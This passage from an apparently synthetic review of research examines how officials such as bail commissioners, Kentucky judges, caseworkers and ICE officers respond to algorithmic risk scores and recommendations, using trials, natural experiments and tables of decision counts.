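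Bankers with the discriminatory system got back about 110 units on each loan of 100, and would have got back 120 by always following its advice. But the researchers had trained the systems on the same pool of applicants, which probably made the advice look better than it would have been with new applicants.

Gaudeul and colleagues call this pattern algorithm aversion. Their evidence that the professionals resisted the advice is stronger than their evidence that they resisted it because it came from an algorithm, since nobody in the experiment received the same grades from a human adviser. The professionals might have ignored a colleague just as often. Asking them would not have helped much, because those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it.

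### Language models and frontline staff

Other researchers have found that people are cautious about AI advice, or selective in using it. In an experiment published in 2023, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen found that frontline officials trusted an AI system's recommendations when these confirmed their professional judgment. Such officials could agree with the advice often without depending on it much. Utrecht University's *How AI Shapes Our Security Decisions* describes a pilot study of computer security decisions in which people trusted identical advice less when they thought it came from AI. The pilot repeats the Dutch comparison, but its early findings are about trust, not decisions.

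These findings may not apply well to officials who use a chatbot every day. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc point out that researchers have documented automation bias among pilots and doctors, who had long worked with reliable machines. Only 21% of the citizens who saw the algorithm's scores knew that public bodies used algorithms. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expect that deference could grow as officials gain experience with systems that perform well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that people's early experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later, which an experiment with a single decision can't measure.

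Officials have since gained a good deal of experience. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey of public-sector workers in several countries, found that ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini are now the dominant tools, and that workers have mostly adopted them on their own instead of waiting for their employers. Frontline staff use them at least as much as their colleagues but know less about the rules. Three-quarters of users were optimistic about AI in their field, compared with under 40% of non-users, although optimists may be more likely to try it.

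No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the Dutch comparison with civil servants and a language model. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context*, a Central Bank of Ireland study by Walsh and Nugent (2025), measured the quality and speed of work. On a document-comprehension task, people with generative AI scored 17% higher and improved their completion time by 34%. *Chat-Up*, by Frisch-Aviram, Spanghero Lotta and Jordão de Carvalho, surveyed 279 frontline officials about whether they would use language models against their organisation's rules. Neither study was designed to measure how often people accept a wrong answer.

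The closest evidence comes from Los Angeles, where Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations. They help people apply for food stamps but do not decide who gets them, so they were not officials either. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group had no help, and the others saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers wrote the suggestions in advance, which let them set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%.

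The caseworkers got 49% of the questions right without help, and those with the most accurate chatbots got 76%. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy a lot, especially on easy questions, where it fell from 75% without help to about 30%. Wrong suggestions therefore changed at least 45 in every 100 answers to these questions, though only four easy questions appeared with one.

The same caseworkers also rejected much correct advice, answering only 65% of the hard questions correctly even when every suggestion was right. They could not tell good chatbots from bad ones, as their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its true accuracy (0.04). They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and this rate did not vary significantly with the chatbot's quality.

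The caseworkers often accepted wrong advice, whereas the Dutch participants mostly rejected the score. The Dutch participants had a reason to doubt it, because the screen showed a bad evaluation of somebody else. The caseworkers were answering difficult questions, and the researchers had asked them not to look anything up. Whether people accept an algorithm's advice may well depend on whether they have a reason to doubt it. An official with a summary of a long file and no time to read the original is closer to the caseworkers' position.

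The Los Angeles experiment can't show that people defer to machines in particular, because no group received the same suggestions from a human expert. The caseworkers might have accepted an expert's wrong suggestions just as often.

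## Wisconsin: a randomised trial of risk scores in bail hearings

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, officials deciding bail in Dane County, Wisconsin, saw a computer-generated risk assessment in a random half of their cases. Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab ran the trial with the county, which also calculated assessments for the other half but withheld them. In the interim data, decisions matched the advice in 75.5% of cases when officials saw it and 69.9% when they did not. The advice changed some decisions, but most of the agreement would have occurred without it.

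### From criminal record to recommendation

The advice came from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a points formula that dozens of American jurisdictions use. It uses nine factors covering a person's criminal history and age, but not race or gender. It produces separate scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no warning about violent crime. A second fixed formula, the Decision Making Framework (DMF), combines these with local policy, such as how much risk the county will tolerate, and recommends either a signature bond or cash bail. A signature bond lets a person go home after signing a promise to return to court, without any payment, while cash bail requires them to deposit the money first.

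A court official called a commissioner makes the decision about two days after the arrest, in a hearing that typically lasts three to seven minutes. The commissioner has a police officer's sworn account of the incident, can look up court records, and hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. During the trial, the commissioner also got a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the criminal record used to produce them if the case number was even. If it was odd, the software blocked printing. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* that no county official they spoke to could think of a way to manipulate the numbers.

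This design avoids two problems that made the Polish figures hard to interpret. Court staff calculated the scores from official records, so the commissioner could not influence a score by choosing the inputs. Researchers could also observe what the commissioner decided in cases without a printout, whereas nobody could observe unaided decisions in Poland.

### Counting the decisions that changed

Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed interim data from the first 12 of the trial's 30 months, which covered roughly 40% of the cases. They kept only each person's first arrest in that period, which left 1,891 cases.

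| Advice and decision | Commissioner did not see the advice | Commissioner saw the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Both cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Advice was cash bail, decision was signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Advice was signature bond, decision was cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| **All cases** | **943** | **948** |
| **Agreement** | **659 (69.9%)** | **716 (75.5%)** |

The difference of 5.6 percentage points is the measured influence of the advice. Its standard error is 2.0, so the true figure probably lies between about 2 and 10 points.

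The 69.9% agreement without the printout is less impressive than it looks, because signature bonds were so common. Recommending one in every case would have matched 705 of the 943 unaided decisions, or 74.8%.

Commissioners followed the tool's recommendation more often when they saw the printout, whether it recommended cash bail or a signature bond. Where the tool recommended cash bail, commissioners set it in 43% of cases without the printout and 52% with it. Where the tool recommended a signature bond, they ordered one in 85% of cases without the printout and 89% with it. The second increase is small enough that it could be due to chance if considered alone. There was also less room for an increase, since commissioners already ordered signature bonds in most of these cases without the printout.

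These two shifts cancelled out. Commissioners ordered 705 signature bonds in each group, and the share of people who got cash bail hardly differed (25.2% without the printout and 25.6% with it). Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) compared the totals in an earlier analysis of the same trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, and found little overall effect on decisions. An agency that tracked only its bail rate would reach the same conclusion and miss the change in who got cash bail.

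The 5.6 points are a net figure, as with the two imaginary offices, so they give only a lower limit for the share of decisions changed. A decision could move away from the advice if, for example, the printout recommended release but showed a pending case that the commissioner would otherwise have missed. If the printout moved 8 in every 100 decisions towards the advice and 2.4 away from it, agreement would rise by 5.6 points, but 10.4 decisions would have changed.

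The same table also gives an upper limit on the share of decisions that the printout changed. With only two options, a changed decision must disagree with the advice either when the commissioner sees it or when they don't, but not both. The share therefore can't exceed the sum of the two disagreement rates, 30.1% plus 24.5%, or 54.6%. To approach that limit, the printout would have to push commissioners away from its recommendation almost as often as towards it, which is hard to believe. But the trial can't rule it out, because nobody decided the same case both with and without the advice.

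The calculation also ignores the amount of bail, so it treats a switch from $200 to $5,000 as no change. Greiner and colleagues found that amounts tended to be lower when the printout indicated low risk and higher when it indicated high risk. They also found that bail decisions varied noticeably less from case to case when the commissioner had a printout.

The printout had a stronger effect on people with high scores than on average. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results of the full trial. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new arrest, 58% got a signature bond in cases without the printout, compared with 45% in cases with it. Most of this drop was matched by a rise in bail of $500 or less.

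### One commissioner and one printout

Nearly all of this evidence concerns the decisions of Commissioner Jason Hanson, who conducted the "overwhelming majority" of the hearings, according to Greiner and colleagues. The standard error of 2.0 accounts for chance in which cases got a printout, but not for differences between judges. A trial with a different commissioner could have found a much larger effect, or none.

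Like Hanson, Commissioner Brian Asmus used the tool. The Associated Press (2019) described a hearing in which he had to decide on bail for a man with three pending misdemeanour cases and a missed court date. Asmus called it a close call, said he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment", and ordered a signature bond. PBS Wisconsin reported that the man returned to court two months later with no new crimes on his record, and that the tool appeared to have helped Asmus make the right decision.

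The printout may have changed Asmus's decision. If the advice changes only a small share of decisions, one would expect those to be close calls. But Asmus might have ordered the same bond without the printout, and the man's good behaviour shows only that releasing him worked out.

Hanson told the researchers that he looked first at the printout's score for missing court and the record behind it, and then at whether the person had another case pending, which the prosecutor did not always know. He said he paid less attention to the recommendation because he doubted that it rested on evidence. The 5.6 points measure the effect of the whole printout, so some of that effect may come from facts that a plain list of past cases would also have supplied. To separate the effect of those facts from that of the scores and recommendation, the county would have needed a third group of hearings in which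 the commissioner got only the list.

The assessment may also have influenced Hanson through the lawyers. The prosecutor and the defence lawyer got copies of the printout, and Hanson often asked them why they wanted something different from its recommendation. If nobody mentioned the assessment, a member of the court staff often brought it up.

Hanson also said that he became better at guessing the assessment in cases without a printout. If he acted on those guesses, the tool influenced his decisions in those cases too, and the trial understates its influence. Giving the advice to some officials and withholding it from others would reduce this problem, since officials in the second group would never learn how the tool scores people. But that requires many officials, and one commissioner did most of the work in Dane County.

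The trial also tested only what happens when the advice is absent. Nobody deliberately gave Hanson a wrong score, so the results can't show how he would have responded if the tool had started making mistakes.

### Whether the advice helped

Hanson called the assessment "the best tool I have" and believed it improved his decisions. When a researcher asked what he would say if it turned out to have no effect on missed court dates, new crimes or time in jail, he replied that he would be "astonished".

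The full trial found no significant effect on any of them. Danser and colleagues report that 28% of people whose commissioner had a printout had a new arrest or citation before their case ended, compared with 27% of the others. They also found no change in racial disparities. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that paid to develop the PSA, helped fund the research, so its interests can hardly explain the disappointing result.

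Individual decisions could be more accurate even if outcomes were similar, so Ben-Michael and colleagues tested accuracy directly. They counted a signature bond as a mistake if the person then missed court or committed a new crime, and cash bail as a mistake if the person would have done neither on a signature bond.

Researchers can't observe the second kind of mistake, because they can't see how people who got cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. They call this the selective labels problem, since the decision under study determines which outcomes they see. Studying only the people with signature bonds doesn't solve it, because the commissioner chose them for looking safer, perhaps based on something in the hearing that no database records.

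Random assignment gets round this problem because the two groups of cases should contain the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. Each of those people gets either a signature bond, which is correct, or cash bail, which is unnecessary. If the share of correct signature bonds is higher in one group, the share of unnecessary cash bail must be lower there by the same amount, even though nobody can identify the people who were spared it.

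The counts that Imai and colleagues published, from a slightly earlier version of the interim data, show how this works for new crimes:

| Share of all cases | Without the printout | With the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 of 943 (52.4%) | 503 of 948 (53.1%) |
| Signature bond, new crime | 211 of 943 (22.4%) | 202 of 948 (21.3%) |

Correct signature bonds rose by 0.7 points, so unnecessary cash bail must have fallen by about as much. Mistaken signature bonds fell by 1.1 points. Together, the two kinds of mistake fell by just under two points, which could easily be chance. The same calculation for missed court dates gives a rise in mistakes of just under one point. With the updated data and more refined methods, Ben-Michael and colleagues likewise found no significant change in accuracy for any outcome.

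It is harder to judge how the tool would have done alone, because it never decided a case. When the tool and the commissioner made the same choice, they were right or wrong together, so only their disagreements can show which did better. In 357 cases the tool recommended cash bail and the commissioner ordered a signature bond, so the researchers know what the person did after that decision. In another 159 cases the commissioner ordered cash bail against the tool's recommendation, and the researchers can't know what the person would have done on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated the best and worst results the tool could have had, given the data. They found that it would have imposed unnecessary cash bail substantially more often than the commissioner did. When they judged decisions by whether the person committed a new violent crime, the tool's overall error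 rate was also significantly higher.

The researchers also asked how much worse one kind of mistake would have to be than the other for the tool to do better than the commissioner deciding unaided. For missed court dates, the commissioner's unaided decisions were better if unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. Below that ratio, the data did not show which was better. The tool was never clearly better at any weight from 0.01 to 100, whichever outcome they used. They gave the same facts to Llama 3, a now-old language model, and it was also harsher and less accurate than the commissioner.

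Danser and colleagues tentatively suggest two reasons for the lack of effect on outcomes. The PSA may have predicted poorly in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only somewhat more often than people with low scores. The type of bail may also have made little difference to behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If so, even a commissioner who always followed excellent advice could have done little to reduce crime or missed court dates. The lack of effect on outcomes is therefore not evidence that the advice had little influence on decisions.

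The county ended the randomisation before these results were available. A December 2019 memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), announced that staff would print the assessment for every eligible defendant in custody from 3 January 2020. With no decisions made without it left to compare, the county could no longer find out whether its commissioners depended on the tool more as they got used to it.

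### Judges who override a better predictor

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a working paper since published in the *Review of Economic Studies*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail decisions in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, where judges see an algorithm's recommendation and often override it. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. These findings are much less favourable to judges than the Dane County results, which might suggest that judges are right to ignore risk scores.

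Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or faced a new arrest if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest scores. This required estimating how people the judge had detained would have behaved, which is the selective labels problem again. They relied on cases going to judges more or less at random, and on some judges being much more lenient than others. They looked at how misconduct rose as judges released more people with similar scores, and used this to estimate what would happen if judges released all of them. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

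The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they test different things. Angelova and colleagues hold the release rate fixed, so they test only whether judges or the algorithm are better at identifying risky defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues test the recommendation as it stood, including the county's threshold for recommending cash bail. The Dane County tool recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while commissioners set it in about 25%.

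A tool that predicts risk well can still make poor recommendations if its cut-off is too harsh. Suppose 10 out of 100 people will get into trouble, and a tool ranks all 100 perfectly by risk. If it recommends cash bail for the top 36, it catches all 10 but makes 26 mistakes by recommending bail for people who don't need it. A mediocre judge who sets bail for 25 people and catches only 6 of the 10 makes 23 mistakes, because 19 people get bail unnecessarily and 4 are missed. The more lenient judge makes fewer mistakes, but the tool would make only 15 if it also stopped at 25 people. Dane County's tool was far from a perfect predictor, but its cut-off, which the county could have changed, may partly explain why it did worse than the commissioner.

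The quality of the judge matters too. Angelova and colleagues found that 10% of judges beat the algorithm when they overrode it, and Hanson may be as good as those judges. The better judges seem to have made good use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state address, and became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

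However, the Dane County trial doesn't show that Hanson's overrides were skilful. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed cases where the tool recommended cash bail separately from those where it recommended release, and found no significant evidence in either group that seeing the advice helped him override it correctly.

An agency can learn little from a judge's override rate about whether the judge is strong or weak. In Angelova and colleagues' data, both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper. A rule that made overrides harder would prevent many mistakes by the weak judges, but it would also hinder the strong judges, who improve on the algorithm.

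### Evidence from other courts

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed the evidence and found "at most modest" effects on judges' decisions. They give most weight to the Dane County trial, which they describe as the first randomised field trial of such a tool with judges. The other evidence in their review also suggests small effects, but it is weaker. One analysis pooled 22 observational studies and found small reductions in incarceration, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. In a laboratory experiment, people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In Virginia, the influence of a sentencing tool seems to have declined over time.

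The review also finds no sign of over-reliance, partly because judges override these tools so often. That inference is shakier, since a judge who overrides often may still accept many wrong recommendations. Agreement is also easily mistaken for influence. The review reports that judges in Dane County followed 70% of recommendations, but that figure is how often their decisions matched recommendations they had not seen.

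"At most modest" may be a fair summary of the average effect, but the evidence covers a few tools, nearly all American and most of them simple points formulas. Effects also vary from place to place. Albright, for example, found a larger one in Kentucky.

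## Kentucky: judges before and after recommendations were added to scores

The Dane County trial could not separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the rest of the printout. A change in Kentucky law comes closer. Judges there could already learn whether a formula rated a defendant as low, moderate or high risk. From 8 June 2011, they were also advised not to set money bail for anyone rated low or moderate. Albright estimates that this advice alone made release without money bail 30–40% more common among defendants just below the cut-off for high risk.

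### Twelve questions and a phone call

The formula consisted of 12 yes-or-no questions. A pretrial officer, who worked for the court, interviewed the defendant and added up the points, which could range from 0 to 24. A pending case added 7 points, for example, and an earlier misdemeanour conviction added 2. A total of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high.

Within 24 hours of the booking, the officer phoned a judge and described the defendant and the alleged incident. The judge set bail a few minutes later, without the defendant on the line. Officers told judges the risk level but not the number of points. Albright calculated the points from court records so she could identify defendants who scored just below the "high" risk level.

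Money bail can keep people in jail for a long time before any conviction. In a 2018 Kentucky case that McKay describes, the judge set bail at $7,500 and the defendant, who could not pay, spent 83 days in jail awaiting trial.

Kentucky's legislature wanted to reduce its jail population, so it had the recommendation to waive money bail apply to every score below 14. This covered the low and moderate risk cases, about 90% of the total. Judges had been waiving money bail in only 32% of cases, and a recommendation matching that rate would have applied only to scores below 4. Judges could still refuse the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

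### Two ways to measure the effect

The law created a natural experiment, meaning a change made for other reasons that lets researchers compare similar cases with and without the advice. Albright used about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, a period when the formula stayed the same.

Her first method compares the change over time in low- and moderate-risk cases with the change in high-risk cases, which got no recommendation. If publicity about crowded jails had made judges more lenient towards everyone, they would also have waived money bail more often in high-risk cases, but there was no similar rise there. In low- and moderate-risk cases, the share in which judges waived money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 31%, an increase of roughly 50%. The rate rose at every score from 0 to 13.

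This method can still give a wrong result if something else changed only for the lower-risk cases. The law, which was about 150 pages long, also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours. That could have changed which defendants came before a judge, so Albright excluded those charges.

Her second method compares cases on either side of the cut-off. A defendant with 13 points is not very different from one with 14, but after June 2011 the recommendation to waive money bail applied only to the first. Albright estimated the jump in leniency at the cut-off to be 12.7 percentage points.

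The recommendation can't account for all of that jump. Defendants with a score of 13 are also labelled "moderate" instead of "high", and defendants just above the cut-off were noticeably more likely to have a felony conviction. But both differences existed before the law, when the jump was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting the earlier jump from the later one leaves 6.2 percentage points. Judges waived money bail for only 16% of defendants with a score of 14, so this is an increase of about 40%.

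### Separating the advice from the score

With both methods, part of the measured effect could come from the risk level rather than the recommendation. Before the law, officers and judges could leave the risk level out of their conversation. The law introduced the recommendation and made it compulsory to consider the risk level at the same time, so some judges may have been hearing risk levels for the first time.

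Albright dealt with this by looking at the other cut-off, between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't.

| Jump in leniency at the cut-off | Before the law | After the law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between low and moderate (label changes) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |
| Between moderate and high (label and advice change) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |

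If every judge considered the label once the law required it, the full effect of being labeled low instead of moderate risk is 9.9 points. The earlier jump was about 80% as large, which suggests that judges were already using risk levels in about 80% of cases.

In the other 20% of cases, the label was new, so it could explain some of the 6.2 points at the higher cut-off. It would explain the most if it had caused all of the earlier 6.5-point jump and felony convictions had caused none of it. Since judges used the label in only 80% of cases, its full effect would then be 6.5 divided by 0.8, or 8.1 points. A fifth of that is 1.6 points, which leaves 4.6 for the recommendation. If the label had no effect, the recommendation would explain all 6.2 points. Dividing 4.6 and 6.2 by the 16% starting rate gives Albright's range of 30–40%.

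The range depends heavily on the 80% estimate, which is uncertain because Albright had less than three months of data from before the law. If judges had used risk levels in only half of cases, the same arithmetic would allow the label to explain all 6.2 points. The calculation also assumes that judges who had ignored the levels reacted the same way as other judges once they had to consider them.

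A simpler check doesn't rely on the 80% figure. Some defendants faced only a misdemeanour charge and scored 0, with no convictions, pending cases or missed court dates. A judge could tell that they were low risk without a formula, so hearing the label should have made little difference. Judges still waived money bail for them more often after the law, by about 15 percentage points from a starting rate of 66%. This is probably the best evidence that the recommendation had an effect of its own.

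### Information or protection from blame

A recommendation could change a judge's decision by informing the judge about the defendant's risk. It could also do so by making a mistake less damaging to the judge personally, because someone else would share the blame. Albright set out both explanations in a simple model of what a judge stands to lose.

In the model, a judge who sets money bail bears some cost if the defendant ends up in jail. A judge who waives it bears a cost if the defendant then misses court or is arrested again, because the public sees a mistake. The judge sets money bail when

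*chance of detention × cost of detention < chance of misconduct × cost of misconduct*

For example, a judge might think a defendant has a 10% chance of misconduct. Money bail would keep the defendant in jail half the time, and the judge gives that outcome a weight of 1, so the left side is 0.5. If the judge gives the blame for a mistaken release a weight of 8, the right side is 0.8 and the judge sets money bail. The legislature then recommends release, which lets the judge point to the recommendation if the release turns out to be a mistake. If that halves the weight of the blame to 4, the right side falls to 0.4 and the judge waives money bail, even though the judge's estimate of the defendant's risk hasn't changed.

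After recommendations were added, leniency rose in low- and moderate-risk cases and stayed the same in high-risk ones, as expected if the recommendations reduced blame. If they had only conveyed the risk level, they should have changed nothing for judges who already knew it.

Inconvenience is an unlikely explanation, since refusing took much less effort than it did in Poland.

The recommendations may still have influenced judges by giving them information. The risk levels only ranked defendants, so a judge who heard "moderate" knew that the person was riskier than someone rated "low", but not whether the chance of misconduct was 10% or 40%. When the legislature recommended release for moderate-risk defendants, judges may have inferred that such people were safer than they had thought. This explanation works less well for defendants with no record and a minor charge, because judges had little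 to learn about them but became more lenient towards them too.

Some judges may also have thought they ought to respect a policy the legislature had adopted, regardless of who would be blamed. Albright's results can't rule this out, because she had only anecdotes, and no direct measure, of how much blame judges expected. In New York City, court observers heard judges say they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a prosecutor faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail killed people, and part of the criticism was that the bail did not fit his risk assessment. A stronger test would compare judges facing a contested election with judges who had no opponent.

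Other research suggests that shared blame only partly protects judges. *Pretrial risk assessment algorithms research* (techyes, 2024), a reposted news story, describes a study by Esthappan in which judges often deferred to risk scores when a charge seemed to result from poverty or addiction, and saw little risk to their reputations in those cases. If scores fully protected judges from blame, one would expect judges to rely on them most when a mistake could end their careers.

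Kentucky's legislature also backed the recommendation. Advice from a software company or a county working group might give judges much less protection.

If officials follow advice in large part to protect themselves, teaching them to judge risk more accurately will not remove that motive. The imaginary judge had the right estimate, 10%, both before and after the recommendation. Training in the limits of algorithms would not help either, since an official can know that a recommendation is poor and still prefer to have it on file. An agency would have to change what happens to officials after a mistake. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) point to New Jersey, where the jail population fell sharply after a bail reform that included risk assessment. Judges there are appointed by the governor, and two governors in a row supported the reform, while Kentucky's judges have to win elections. New Jersey made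 many other changes at the same time, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Frequent refusals and a fading effect

Stevenson and Doleac found that the median Kentucky judge followed the recommendation to waive money bail for only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants. Some judges followed it in more than 70% of cases, and others almost never did.

The recommendation changed the decision in about 15 of every 100 cases to which it applied, if the first method is right and few judges moved the other way. Yet an auditor would probably conclude from the high override rate that the recommendation hardly mattered. The rate was high mainly because the legislature had asked for much more leniency than judges were used to giving.

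The effect on the number of people in jail was smaller. Stevenson and Doleac calculate that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendation. It actually rose by 4 points, from 63% to 67%. This is compatible with Albright's 15 points, which measure the change in judges' bail decisions rather than in releases. Many defendants would pay their bail and go home anyway, so waiving it for them doesn't change who is in jail.

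Within a couple of years, even that small gain had disappeared, and the release rate was lower than before the reform. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) was the first study of the Kentucky law. According to The Intercept (2020), Stevenson found that release without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points at first, but more than half of the gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. She told the reporter that judges "were going back to their prior ways."

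Nobody has established the cause of the decline. Judges may have found that voters blamed them anyway, or the policy may have lost its novelty. Kentucky also replaced its formula in July 2013 with the Public Safety Assessment, the tool later tested in Dane County, so the change of tool may explain some of the decline. Albright's data end just before that switch, so her estimates describe the first two years of the policy. An agency that relied on them in 2016 would have overestimated how much its judges depended on the advice.

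### Black and white defendants

In a March 2024 version of her paper, Albright found that the same recommendation raised the rate of release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 points for Black defendants. The 2025 version omits this analysis. Before the law, low- and moderate-risk defendants of both races were about equally likely to avoid money bail. Afterwards there was a gap of about 10 points, which also appeared between Black and white defendants with identical scores.

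If judges had followed every recommendation, the gap between Black and white defendants would have been smaller. Black defendants had somewhat higher scores on average, so 91.5% of them would have avoided money bail, compared with 94.8% of white defendants. Albright reports actual rates of 36.7% and 46%.

Most of this racial difference seems to come from differences between judges rather than from selective adherence, in which judges accept lenient advice for white defendants and reject it for Black ones. When Albright allowed for each judge's own response to the law, the racial difference shrank by about three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Judges who saw mostly white defendants had become much more lenient towards everyone, while judges who saw more Black defendants had changed less. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of a judge's defendants who were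 Black, the judge's response to the recommendation was about 4 points weaker. Stevenson had earlier found the same pattern between courts.

Albright suggests that a recommendation may give elected judges less protection from political criticism in racially mixed places. The pattern remained when she accounted for judges' race, gender and experience, and for local crime. It was no longer statistically significant when she accounted for whether a county was rural, so it may partly reflect differences between urban and rural counties.

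Comparing override rates by race statewide would have revealed the gap but probably led to the wrong conclusion about its source. An agency that wants to know whether individual officials apply advice selectively has to compare how each official treats different groups. In more than half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants were Black, so this comparison would be difficult to make for many judges.

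## US immigration detention: what happened when the software stopped recommending release

On 5 June 2017, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people for immigration violations, changed the software that advises its officers on whom to detain. From then on the software never recommended release, although officers could still release people. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, found that releases fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%.

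### The tool and its shrinking list of options

ICE introduced the software, called the Risk Classification Assessment, nationwide in January 2013. *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) describes how it works. An officer interviews the arrested person, and the software combines the answers with criminal and immigration records. It notes vulnerabilities such as pregnancy or serious illness, and checks whether the law requires detention. It then rates the person's danger to the public and risk of absconding, each as low, medium or high.

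The two ratings determine the recommendation. At first there were four possibilities: detain the person, detain them but allow release on bond (money they lose if they fail to appear), release them, or leave the choice to a supervisor. The officer had to agree with the recommendation or explain why they disagreed, and a supervisor then made the final decision. The law allowed detention, bond or release for anyone whose detention was not mandatory.

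In a February 2015 update, under President Obama, ICE removed "bond" from the list of recommendations its software could make. *Declaration of David Hausman* (2020), prepared for a lawsuit against ICE, reports that officers in the agency's New York office allowed bond in 559 of 3,920 cases in 2014, but in only 1 of 1,524 in 2016. The same update changed the scoring to fit new enforcement priorities, so removing the recommendation may not explain the whole drop.

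The software stopped recommending release in June 2017, under President Trump. The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, said it removed the "release" option so that ICE's procedures would match the president's executive order on border security, according to Government Executive's *Border Agents Hacked Their 'Risk Assessment' System To Recommend Detention*. The order called for an end to "catch and release", the practice of letting people go while they waited for their deportation hearings. ICE's lawyers later told a court that a supervisory officer makes the final decision in each case after using the tool.

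### Separating the edit from the politics

Releases might have fallen in 2017 without any change to the software. Trump took office in January, and in February the department told officers to treat all immigration violations alike. Hausman therefore used regression discontinuity in time, which tests for a sudden jump in decisions at the date of a change. If officers had gradually become stricter, releases would have fallen gradually too, and a new government in January can't easily explain a sharp drop in early June.

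The New York figures show why the exact date of the edit matters. The table covers people the tool rated low on both danger and risk of absconding. Subtracting some of the totals in Hausman's declaration from others gives separate figures for 2017 before and after the edit.

| Period | Low-risk people | Tool recommended release | Released without bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 113 | 82 | 47 (42%) |
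| 1 January to 5 June 2017 | 155 | 148 | 31 (20%) |
| 6 June to 31 December 2017 | 89 | 0 | 2 (2%) |
| 2018 | 163 | 0 | 5 (3%) |

The release rate fell by 22 percentage points before the edit to the software and by another 18 after it. In the first five months of 2017, the software recommended release for nearly all of these people, but the office released only a fifth of them. Someone who compared only 2016 with 2018 would wrongly attribute the whole decline to the edit.

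Even the drop from 20% to 2% probably overstates the effect of the edit in New York, because officers were becoming stricter throughout the spring. Koulish and Evans found that the override rate for people rated a low danger to the public rose from about 15% in February to almost 40% in May. Hausman's 2025 estimate is more convincing because it is based on a test for an abrupt change at the date of the edit.

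That estimate still can't isolate the effect of deleting one recommendation, because ICE changed other parts of the tool on the same day. The new version referred cases to supervisors two-thirds less often, changed the scores for risk of absconding, and recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases. The old version may have referred some of the people who lost their chance of release to a supervisor. The fall of five percentage points therefore measures the combined effect of the whole update and anything else that changed at the same time, such as a new instruction from managers.

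The method also provides little evidence about the edit's long-run effects. If an office would have stopped releasing people by the end of 2017 anyway, the June edit only brought the change forward by a few months.

### Trust in the software or obedience to managers

Before the edit, officers almost never overrode a recommendation to detain. They did so only slightly more often afterwards, even though the tool was recommending detention for many more people. Hausman concludes that they barely adjusted their reliance on the tool when its advice changed. They may have trusted its risk assessments, or they may have taken the removal of the "release" recommendation as a sign of what their managers wanted.

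Before the edit, ICE officers rejected well over half of the tool's recommendations to release, which suggests that they did not trust it in general. They seem to have accepted its advice mainly when it recommended detention, which also carried less risk of blame for the officer, as setting money bail did for the Kentucky judges. Hausman knows of no setting in which judges virtually never overrode a tool's advice to detain, and suggests that ICE officers may almost never override it because they lack a judge's independence.

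After the edit, supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release against the tool's advice. This suggests that officers were also responding to their managers, since any who noticed the change would have had good reason to stop ordering such releases, whatever they thought of the software.

In New York, the tool had not recommended detention for most of the low-risk people whom the office detained after the edit. In 2018 it recommended detention for 19 of the 163 low-risk people and left the decision on the other 144 to a supervisor. The office detained 158 of the 163, so it detained at least 139 people without a recommendation from the tool, and faith in the tool's advice can't explain those decisions.

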